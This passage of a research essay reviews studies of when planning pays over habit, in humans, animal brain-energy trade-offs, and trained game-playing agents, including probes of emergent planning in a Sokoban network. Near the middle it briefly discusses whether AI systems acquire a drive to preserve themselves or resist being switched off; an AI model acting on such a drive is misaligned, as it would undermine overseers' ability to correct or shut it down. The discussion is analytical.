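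If the first spaceship makes an unusual trip to the purple planet and an alien there gives a reward, habit makes the participant more likely to pick the first spaceship again. A planner switches to the second spaceship, which is more likely to reach the purple planet. People's choices usually show a mixture of both patterns.

Researchers had assumed that planning earned more in this task and that people who relied on habit were giving up reward to save effort. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, checked this by simulating players who mixed planning and habit in different proportions. Planning earned almost nothing extra, however fast the players learned and however randomly they chose. Kool and colleagues found five reasons:

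- The aliens' chances of paying out were too similar, differing by only about 17 percentage points on average.
- The chances changed so slowly that habit could keep up with them.
- The planner's chosen spaceship went to the wrong planet 30 per cent of the time.
- Each planet had two aliens, so whichever planet the participant reached was likely to have a fairly good one.
- A single win or loss revealed little about an alien's chances.

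The misdirected flights and uninformative payouts reduce the gain from planning much as Barak and Edelman expect noise to reduce it in business. Fixing any one of the five problems made little difference, but fixing all five made the link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

In the redesigned task, each round starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the purple one. Each planet has a single alien, whose payout ranges from −4 to +5 points and changes quickly. After a good payout on the red planet, a planner will favour the red-bound ship in both pairs, while someone acting from habit will favour only the ship they just took.

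Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online to play 125 rounds of either the old task or the new one, and analysed the data from 381 of them. They fitted a model to each person's choices to estimate a planning weight, from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. The median weight was 0.27 in the old task and 0.48 in the new one. The weight's correlation with earnings was 0.10 in the old task, which could easily be chance, and 0.55 in the new one. In the new task, the fitted line rises from 0.58 points a round for pure habit to 1.25 for pure planning.

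People therefore planned more in the task where planning earned more points. This supports the second theory, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. Kool and colleagues point out that predictable flights or the threat of losing points might have prompted people to plan without weighing the benefits against the effort. A cleaner test would keep the rules fixed and change only how much the points are worth.

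How much people planned also depended only loosely on how much planning was rewarded. A quarter of the people in the new task had estimated weights of 0.04 or less, although planning would have roughly doubled their points. Some of that spread is measurement error, since the estimated weights correlated with the true ones at only 0.68 in simulations. In the old task, people planned to some extent even though it brought no benefit. Kool and colleagues suggest that these people may have expected planning to help because it usually does in ordinary life.

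### Making planning harder

Other experiments keep the reward the same and make planning harder. Gershman and colleagues report that when people have to hold other information in memory during the two-step task, their choices look like pure habit. Time limits have a similar effect. In an experiment that Sezener and colleagues discuss, people had either 2,000 or 700 milliseconds to find their way through a three-step tree of choices. Both groups planned part of the way and used stored values for the rest, but the group with less time switched sooner.

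Sezener and colleagues call this method plan-until-habit. Their model describes how an agent could decide where to look ahead and when to stop.

1. The agent estimates each possible course of action by adding up the rewards it has predicted so far and the stored value of the place where the prediction ends.
2. For each course, it works out how much one more step of lookahead would be expected to improve its choice.
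3. If the largest of these improvements is worth more than the step costs, it takes that step and goes back to the beginning.
4. Otherwise it stops planning and acts.

The reward an agent forgoes by taking a step is its average reward per unit of time, multiplied by the time the step takes. If a robot normally earns 30 pence a minute and a step takes two seconds, the step costs a penny.

Suppose the robot expects route A to take 20 minutes. Its stored value for route B is 23 minutes, but looking further ahead will show that B really takes either 17 or 29, with equal chances. Half the time, the robot will switch to B and save three minutes, so looking further ahead is worth a minute and a half on average. It would be worth nothing if B took either 29 or 41 minutes, or if experience had narrowed B's range to between 22 and 24, because the robot would take A whatever it found.

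The model can therefore explain why habit takes over from planning with training, and it predicts that planning gets shallower gradually as stored values get more reliable. In a simulated grid, an agent with no experience looked ahead almost equally in all directions, while one with some experience looked mostly towards the goal.

The same reasoning may explain why people stop thinking about a plan once it involves a large loss. Huys and colleagues had people plan two to eight moves through six states, where a few of the moves carried a heavy penalty. People were less likely to find the best sequence if it included one of these moves, and the effect grew with the size of the penalty. They attributed this to a reflex. The model of Sezener and colleagues produced a similar pattern without assuming a reflex, because after a large loss, further thought is unlikely to show that the plan is worth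 choosing.

But the model did better than people on the shortest problems. With two moves there are only four sequences to check, and the simulated players usually found the best one, while people often missed it if it contained a large loss. Either people stop thinking before they run out of time and memory, or large losses do trigger some reflex.

### Thinking time in chess

Laboratory tasks like these have a few steps and a few possible payoffs. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied 12.5 million games on the website Lichess, where each player has a clock and loses if it runs out. To estimate how much thinking could help in each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to choose one move by searching a single move ahead and another by searching up to 15 moves ahead. They defined the benefit of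 computation as how much the deeper search's move improved the chance of winning. In one position, the shallow search favors taking a pawn with the queen. The deeper search shows that this lets the opponent force checkmate, and finds a queen move that prevents it.

Players spent longer on positions where thinking could help more. When the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or roughly 1 per cent of the clock in both. The link was modestly stronger among better players.

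Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they have thought, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. This predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players took longer over such positions even when the deeper search only confirmed the move that looked best at first, which fits the idea that they respond to what they might learn by thinking.

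Russek and colleagues also used the games to calculate how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. Losing twice as much time reduced that chance by more than twice as much, and lost time mattered more when little was left. A player who perfectly weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would think longer when the benefit was greater, but each further increase in benefit would add less thinking time. Real players showed this pattern. The ideal player would also speed up steadily as the clock ran down, but real players were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had prepared their openings.

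This is the broadest evidence that people think more when thinking is worth more, but it is observational. Positions with a high benefit of computation may also have more plausible moves, and people generally take longer to choose among more options. Russek and colleagues think a trade-off between the benefit of thinking and the time it takes is the better explanation, because it also accounts for the differences between fast and slow games. They don't claim that players calculate the value of computation, and a simple rule learned from many games could produce the same behaviour.

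### Practice and planning depth

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured how far ahead people plan in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game has simple rules but about 12 quadrillion possible positions. The researchers built a model that scores positions by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row, searches the most promising moves first, and sometimes misses a pattern. They fitted it to each player's moves and took the length of the best sequence of moves in its search tree as the player's planning depth. The fitted model predicted about 41 per cent of the moves not used in the fitting, and partly predicted how long players thought and where they looked.

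Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point advantage means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points, and overlooking fewer patterns accounted for 46. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also rose by about one move over a hundred games.

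Players moved faster in the later sessions, so the extra depth didn't come from spending more time. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise the important patterns more quickly and so can evaluate more positions per second. In the worked example above, practice would lower c, which makes deeper planning worthwhile.

This result differs from the experiments on rats, in which practice replaced planning with habit, probably because situations repeat less often in four-in-a-row. A rat at a lever faces the same choice hundreds of times, so a stored value is enough. A four-in-a-row player keeps meeting new positions, so stored knowledge helps mainly by making each step of the search faster. If trained networks are similar, stored planning would replace planning on a delivery robot's regular routes but might deepen its planning in an unfamiliar city.

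Van Opheusden and colleagues gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. As expected, players searched deeper with more time, by about 0.6 moves at 20 seconds compared with 5, but they didn't win more. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper.

The exact planning depths are less certain than the changes in depth. The model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, more than they report and more than some earlier studies found. It plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. It also often keeps searching after its chosen move has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Depth still rose with practice under a range of stopping rules.

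### Which of these costs apply to a trained network

Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that how demanding planning is affects when and how deeply people plan. They give little support to the stronger idea that people stop planning when it is very demanding, since even people with only 700 milliseconds to decide did some planning.

Whether trained networks would behave similarly depends on whether planning has similar downsides for them. Planning takes people time and effort, and brains also use energy, which has mattered in evolution. A chess player's clock runs while the player thinks. Many simulated environments pause while the network computes, so planning takes no time in the environment. The formula that Sezener and colleagues use then gives a cost of zero, and any expected improvement justifies another step of planning, up to whatever limit the network's design sets.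 A robot in real traffic does lose time by planning, because the traffic moves while it computes. When the environment pauses, training penalizes planning only if developers add a penalty, as with written reasoning.

Removing any penalty for computation would not guarantee planning either. If Daw, Niv and Dayan are right that the more reliable system controls behavior, habit can take over because it is more reliable than planning. Vendrov's argument that search displaces other useful work within a fixed network also applies without a penalty.

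These experiments are also limited as evidence about training, because the people and rats in them could already plan, and the researchers measured when they did so. The results don't show whether gradient descent would produce the ability to plan or a good way to switch between planning and habit.

The experiments also don't show that an agent pursues shorter-term goals when planning takes more computation. The rules of each task set the goal, and the experiments measured only planning.

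## Evolution and the energy cost of brains

The planners in those experiments evolved their abilities in lineages that had to find enough food to run their brains. If the energy that brains use keeps most animals from evolving much foresight, the price owners pay for compute might similarly limit foresight in AI systems. Biologists have tested for the energy limit in fish, insects, mice and other animals, though they have mostly measured brain size and learning rather than planning.

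### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to *The restless brain*. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello compares a 65-kilogram man with an average mammal of the same size. Their bodies use about the same total energy at rest, although the man's brain uses 14.6 watts and the other mammal's uses 3.0.

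In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a species can evolve a larger brain without using more energy if another organ that uses a lot of energy gets smaller. They called this the expensive-tissue hypothesis. The heart, kidneys, liver and gut all use a lot of energy, but most of them have little room to shrink. The heart has to pump blood around the whole body, and the liver supplies the brain with glucose. The gut can shrink more because its size depends on diet as well as body size.

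The human gut weighs 781 grams less than expected for a primate of our size, and the brain weighs 850 grams more. Gut and brain tissue use similar amounts of energy per gram, so the smaller gut saves about as much energy as the extra brain tissue uses, roughly 9.5 watts. Muscle could not easily have provided the same saving, because 70 per cent of it would have to become tissue that used no energy. Aiello and Wheeler also compared 18 kinds of monkeys and apes, and found that those with large guts for their size tended to have small brains (a correlation of −0.69).

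A small gut works only with food that is easy to digest, such as meat, seeds and sugary fruit. Aiello therefore calls a better diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, meaning that it removed a limit. A "prime mover" would have made a larger brain worth having, and living in larger groups might have been one.

### Breeding for brain size and comparing species

Researchers can test the hypothesis directly by breeding animals for larger brains and checking what else changes. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes such an experiment with guppies. The researchers let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and kept the offspring of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9 per cent larger than the small-brained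 lines, and guts 8 per cent smaller in females and 20 per cent smaller in males. The large-brained females did better at a learning task, but large-brained fish had 19 per cent fewer offspring, as Scientific American reported.

The large-brained guppies did not seem to make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting food better, though the digestion test had only 12 measurements and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Large-brained females grew more slowly when young. In *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016) swapped single scales between large- and small-brained fish. The large-brained fish had a weaker immune reaction to the first foreign scale, so a larger brain may reduce innate immune responses as well as gut size.

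Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) found similar evidence in the wild. In *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, they measured 490 cichlid fish from 54 species in Lake Tanganyika. Species with longer guts had slightly smaller brains, even after the researchers allowed for diet and how closely the species were related. Species with larger brains also laid larger eggs and looked after their young for longer.

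Mammals don't fit the hypothesis as well. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared 100 species, including 23 primates, and found no general trade-off between brain and gut. The usual trade-off was between brain size and fat reserves, as *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011) noted. This is a serious problem for the gut hypothesis as a general rule, since the earlier primate comparison covered far fewer species. It is less of a problem for the hypothesis about human origins because the sample included no humans, as critics quoted in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* pointed out.

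Aiello had doubts about generalising from guppies too. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she asked for similar work on mammals such as mice. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, later studied mice from lines bred for high or low resting energy use. The high-energy mice had larger guts but not larger brains, and they learned faster which bottle held sugar water and which held a bitter liquid. The connections between their brain cells also strengthened more after stimulation. However, the mice were bred for energy use, not brain size, and had no extra brain tissue for a smaller gut to offset, so the result is only weak evidence against the trade-off. It is better evidence that an animal can learn faster without a larger brain.

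At high altitude, oxygen is scarce and keeping warm takes more energy. In *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) measured 113 rodent skulls from high and low ground. In two of the three groups, the high-altitude animals had smaller brain cavities for their skull length. The third group, with only 11 skulls, showed no clear difference. One group was deer mice, some of them born in a laboratory at sea level. Those with highland parents had the smallest brain cavities of all, so the difference is probably inherited.

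Many biologists now prefer a broader version, the expensive-brain hypothesis. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a 2026 study of toads, explains that an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for other energy-intensive functions, including reproduction. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) tested this idea across vertebrates in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* and concluded that differences in relative brain size depend on body temperature and on how much parents invest in their young. The broader hypothesis fits nearly all of these results, partly because it allows so many ways to offset the energy a brain uses that few results could contradict it. There is good evidence that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but much weaker evidence that animals usually offset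 this with a smaller gut.

### Learning when food is short

Experiments on insects measure the drawbacks of an ability directly, without using brain size as a stand-in. Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies from one starting population into a line that learned well and a line that learned poorly. According to *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, the poor learners competed better when food was scarce. Kolss and Kawecki also found the reverse effect, where flies that had adapted to poor food survived better and developed faster but had become worse at learning.

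Other selection experiments produced flies that learned better and died younger, according to *The quick are the dead*. The same paper reports that, among pheasants released into the wild, those that were slow to unlearn an association lived longer. But *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers bred to learn quickly. Within ten generations the wasps readily formed new associations, with only modest drawbacks and no change in brain size.

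Most animals are only moderately good at learning, possibly because of its energy cost. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists two other possible reasons. Better learning may bring no advantage in an animal's surroundings, or the population may lack the genetic variation that selection needs. Likewise, the fact that few species plan far ahead doesn't by itself show that energy costs prevented the others from doing so.

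### Habitats where planning pays

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) looks at the benefit of planning instead of its cost. Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, and because air is much clearer than water, they could see about a hundred times as far. A fish often has about a second to react to a predator, but an animal that sees the predator from far away has time to consider what to do.

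Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. One kind of prey planned each move by simulating up to 5,000 possible future states, using a map of the grid and an accurate model of how the predator moves. With four directions to choose from, it could look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. There are about 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves. The other kind acted on habit, repeating whole routes that had previously led to safety.

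In open water, habit worked as well as planning, however far the prey could see. The successful routes were nearly all alike and kept to the edges of the grid. Habit also worked as well as planning in very cluttered habitats. Planning was clearly better where open ground and cover alternated, as on a savanna. There the prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator to one side, and the best move depended on where the predator was. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's vision in these habitats, prey that planned did no better than prey that acted on habit with long vision.

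Mugan and MacIver tested prey that followed habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when they entered areas with many ways in and out. In the patchy habitats, their survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned constantly. Similarly, a delivery robot might compare routes only when a bridge closes.

The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of planning over behaviour that needs less computation. Once the habit-based prey picked a route, it followed that route to the end, even if the predator stepped in front of it. It was therefore like the robot with a fixed route, not the one with a heuristic policy. A rule such as "when the predator is in view, move behind the nearest obstacle" might have closed much of the gap. The planners also had a perfect map, and their survival rates don't account for the energy their brains would have used. The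 study supports the idea that the value of planning depends heavily on the habitat, but it can't show how much energy planning can use before it stops being worthwhile.

### From energy budgets to compute budgets

Animals have limited energy, so most lineages kept to reflexes, habits and simple learning. Foresight takes more energy, and it evolved mainly where it brought enough benefit. Developers have limited compute, so by analogy most AI systems would end up with heuristic policies, and planners would appear only for tasks that resemble the savanna, where there are several good options and the best one keeps changing.

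Even if the analogy holds, it does not support the claim that planners won't emerge. People are one species among millions, and they have changed the world more than any other. Kaura's blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, while tardigrades can't do the same to people. Likewise, a few AI planners could matter more than many rule-based systems.

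Brain size is also a poor measure of planning, which weakens the analogy. The mice and wasps learned better but didn't have larger brains. Guppies with larger brains also had more neurons, but *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found that brain size didn't predict how they approached a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. None of these experiments tested whether the animals compared the outcomes of possible actions. An animal might also use a large brain mostly for vision or for controlling its limbs.

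The energy a brain uses is also mostly fixed. According to *The restless brain*, working on a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent. A brain running at 14.6 watts uses about 300 kilocalories a day, and an hour of hard thought at 5 per cent above that rate adds about 0.6 kilocalories. In this respect a brain is more like a single forward pass than like written reasoning. Studies of brain size are therefore evidence about the energy needed to maintain the capacity to plan, with little bearing on the energy needed to use it.

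Developers can also buy more compute. Suppose a planner adds a penny of compute to each of a delivery robot's trips and prevents four pence worth of delay. The delivery company gains by using it on every trip, and doesn't have to shrink any other part of the robot. An animal that finds more food by planning can also support a larger brain, but the gain has to come quickly enough for the animal to survive and breed, whereas a company can borrow money and run its planner at a loss for years while improving it. This difference between animals and developers is smaller for a robot that plans using its own battery, and it disappears inside a network of fixed size, where planning uses steps that could go to something else.

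In an essay, Kaura responds to Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, who argued that any mind must give up some abilities to gain others and that specialists will therefore beat generalists. Kaura replies that many of the limits on human intelligence come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would allow faster communication, but ours are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Among people, mental abilities also tend to rise and fall together, which we wouldn't expect if each came at the expense of the others.

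Kaura is right that a machine has no birth canal to limit its size, and the analogy with brains tells us little about the price of compute for AI. But for both animals and machines, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with planning depth, so larger budgets let them plan only slightly further ahead.

### What selects an AI system

Evolution preserves traits that help animals survive and reproduce. In *The Resource Frame*, Eric Drexler (2026) argues that people carry too many expectations from evolution over to AI. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, researchers keep the designs that learn efficiently, and companies release the systems that people find useful. None of these steps rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler therefore expects AI systems, by default, to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task and to have no built-in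 drive to preserve themselves.

He also points out that when one AI team finds a better design, others can adopt it at once, whereas bats could not copy the wings of birds. This weakens the analogy considerably. In evolution, each lineage had to develop foresight through its own long series of small improvements, each of which had to fit into a small genome. If one company finds a way to make planning worthwhile, its competitors don't have to repeat the search, so planning could become common in AI even though it is rare among animals.

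Drexler prefers to compare AI systems with domestic animals. Dairy cows produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did, and they depend on people to look after them. Making so much milk would be a ruinous waste of energy in the wild, but it persists on farms because farmers want the milk and supply the feed. Planning could likewise persist in AI systems if customers want its results enough to pay for the compute. In Aiello's terms, cheap compute would be the releaser and customers' demand would be the mover.

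Drexler's argument bears mostly on the fourth step of the claim about compute, which is whether a system is consequentialist in the worrying sense. A system could plan a delivery route in great detail without having any preference about being switched off afterwards. Drexler grants that AI systems can learn to pursue goals from reinforcement learning, or from text by and about people who want power and expect to go on living. But he thinks developers can change such learned patterns more easily than they could change a drive that organised the whole system.

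He also argues that people who think capable AI must become dangerously autonomous have to show that this happens in every case, while he only has to show that some capable systems can stay under human direction. This is a fair reply to anyone who says disaster is inevitable. It is less helpful for predicting what developers will build, because companies may not choose a safe design even if one exists.

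## Experiments with agents trained on games and simulated control

Researchers can use games and simulated robots to test some of these arguments on trained networks. They can train an agent that plans, then switch the planning off and measure how much worse it does. They can also train a network without giving it a planner and look for plans inside it.

### How training stores the results of search

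AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes the training as a cycle in which search strengthens the network's choices and the network then learns from the stronger games.

1. Before each move, the program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in its search tree. It adds that position and uses the network's estimate of who will win there to update the scores of the moves that led to it. It does this many times.
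2. The program plays a move, favouring the ones the search tried most often.
3. Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move, and its estimates come closer to the actual result of the game.
4. The next search starts from the improved network.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the search then tries them 20, 70 and 10 times. Training pushes the probabilities towards 20, 70 and 10 per cent. When a similar position comes up, the network will favour the second move before any search begins. Over many games, the network stores the results of a large amount of planning.

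MuZero, a later DeepMind program, works much the same way but does not start with the rules. It learns a model that predicts rewards, good moves and long-run value, and uses the model to search.

### When storing a plan pays

Suppose planning costs $1 per decision, a stored policy costs $0.01 per decision, and training the policy costs $1 million. Each decision made with the stored policy saves $0.99, so storing pays after

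1,000,000 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01 million decisions.

This assumes that the stored policy decides as well as the planner. If its decisions are worth 20 cents less on average, the saving falls to 79 cents and the threshold rises to about 1.27 million. If they are worth over 99 cents less, storing the policy never pays for itself.

The decisions also have to resemble the ones the policy trained on. If a delivery company expects 500 unusual bridge closures over the life of its robots, planning routes around all of them costs $500, so no saving on those trips could justify a $1 million training run. Planning on the spot is therefore still better for rare or new situations.

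Jones measured how far training can replace search by training about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9 by 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. Jones had not expected training to substitute for search so easily. He suggests that search during play is efficient because it only has to handle the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

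With this trade-off between training and search, each further increase in training is harder to justify. Suppose the original training took as much compute as searching a million moves. Training ten times as much adds the compute of nine million such moves and saves 14/15 of the search on each move, so the savings match the added training compute after about 9.6 million moves. Another tenfold increase adds the compute of 90 million moves but saves only 14/15 of the remaining search, so it takes about 1.4 billion moves to break even. Unless a system makes an enormous number of decisions, leaving it some search to do will usually take less total compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of playing strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but Jones measured the trade-off between training and search only in Hex.

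*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared run times on a more practical task, in which a single repair crew looks after six machine bearings for 8,000 steps and can service one bearing per step. The planner searched up to 20 steps ahead before every decision and took about 90 minutes to complete the run on an ordinary workstation. Two learned policies took 40 and 68 minutes to train, then 9 and 10 seconds to run. Even including training, each policy took less time than the planner for a single run.

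However, the policies did not make the same decisions as the planner. The planner kept all six bearings working, while one of the policies nearly always let all six fail. This was partly because Lee and colleagues forbade the planner to allow any failure but only penalized the policies for each one. Their cost formula also adds a cost for every step a bearing runs and subtracts nothing for the work it does. When servicing a bearing costs 25, the penalty for a failure must exceed about 6,900 before the planner's schedule costs less than letting every bearing fail.

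At the highest penalty Lee and colleagues tested, 10,000, the planner had the lowest total cost, and the policies still let bearings fail. They suggest that the policies did so because training discounts the future. At their discount rate of 1 per cent per step, a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its size. So the policies saved nearly all of the planner's run time, but they had not learned to act as the planner would.

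### Switching off the search

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested where search helps MuZero. The researchers trained versions of MuZero that used the full search for some purposes and not for others, on eight tasks that included Sokoban, Go on a small board, two Pac-Man games and three simulated robots. In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the complete program scores 100.

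| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead when learning) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training. Turning it off afterward lowered the score by only about a tenth, and only Go and one of the simulated robots depended heavily on search at that stage. A program that looked just two steps ahead during training still learned to play reasonably well, even at Go and Sokoban. This fits the later finding that many game benchmarks have a short effective horizon.

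These results support the third step of the claim about compute, that policies that use less compute perform nearly as well, but only for familiar tasks. Most of the tests used the same game the agents had trained on. The break-even rule suggests that search should matter more in new situations, so Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in new ones. Search with the learned model helped only slightly, and too much of it made the agents worse. Search with an exact simulator of the game helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents using it still performed much worse than agents trained on the test mazes.

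To plan well in a new situation, an agent therefore needs a model that is still accurate there and good estimates of which moves to try and which positions are promising, as well as enough time to search. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's guided search with one that tried every action, performance collapsed, even when the search used the exact simulator. The network had been trained on the positions it usually reached, and its estimates for unusual positions were often wrong. A search that visits many unusual positions is likely to find one whose value the network badly overestimates.

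Researchers in simulated control still use both designs. *HaM-World* (2026) compares two systems that plan before every action with DreamerV3, which learns from imagined experience but acts from a stored policy. Over a short training run of 100,000 steps, the two planners averaged scores of 92 and 83 across six tasks, and DreamerV3 averaged 52. Planning may help more early on, before a stored policy becomes reliable, as Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed for animals. But the systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning.

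### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test for stored planning because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to store the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish in a network with 270 million parameters. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from ten million human games, which produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the best.

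The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, few of which it had seen in training. But in a tournament among programs, it was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, a gap at which the weaker player scores about 8 or 9 points in 100 games.

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much search adds to two programs that normally use it. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470 when it searched 400 times per move instead of playing its network's first choice. Search raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, from 2292 to 2858. Given that gap, Leela without search would score about 4 points in 100 games against Leela with search. A network without search can therefore beat nearly every human player and still lose almost every game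 to the same network with search. Whether policies that use less compute perform "nearly as well" depends on their opponents.

Storing this much planning also took a lot of compute, because Stockfish needed the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor to label the positions. In that time, it could have chosen about half a billion moves at the same 50 milliseconds per option. Even if the network took no compute to run, a developer would have to use it for at least that many moves before it saved compute overall.

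Networks that play chess without search have remained strong. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer 15-layer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level in one forward pass. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. But the strongest programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444, both with search. These ratings are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

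At least one of these networks chooses moves by their predicted outcomes rather than by rules of thumb. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and compares the predictions, much as the robot picks each turn by a learned estimate of the firm's yearly profit. The network plans only one step ahead, but its goal horizon is the end of the game. Storing the planning in the network reduced the compute needed for each decision without shortening that horizon.

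### Plans in a network trained without a planner

A network without a built-in search may also search internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a chess network looks ahead within its own computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further with an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems Bylander studied.

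The agent learned only from reward, with no model of the game and no search procedure. Its three-layer network ran three times before each move and carried its internal state over from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues looked for plans in three stages.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal state. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

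The network built its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In some levels, it started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so in the last stage Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plans, and found strong evidence that the plans cause its moves. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They then edited the internal state to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to direct the agent towards the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent after random edits of similar size. Edits meant to redirect a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts,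 still far more often than random ones.

The agent's plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level. During training, the ability to solve extra levels after such a pause appeared at about the same time as the plans did. An earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often pauses without prompting, and that its plan changes faster while it does. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so it had apparently learned to give up some reward for extra computation when a level required it.

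This result shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone building one in, but Sokoban is a favourable case. Its levels vary and leave few shortcuts to learn, like the randomised mazes for which Vendrov made an exception. The network also reuses its weights, so it can represent search with fewer of them, and it keeps a separate part of its internal state for each square, which makes routes easy to represent. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an ordinary residual network, so reusing weights may not be essential. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment less like a board.

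### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a network with the same design. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers called 59 of these path channels. Most path channels stand for one direction, and a high value at a square means a box or the agent will move in that direction from there.

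1. The first layers detect boxes, targets and the agent, and raise the values of path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Small sets of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, spread a high value to the next square in the channel's direction. Some do this forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels pass the value to a channel for a different direction, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
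3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few moves, which gives another route a chance to form.
4. Where two routes compete for a box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.
5. Other channels read the next move from the surviving route.

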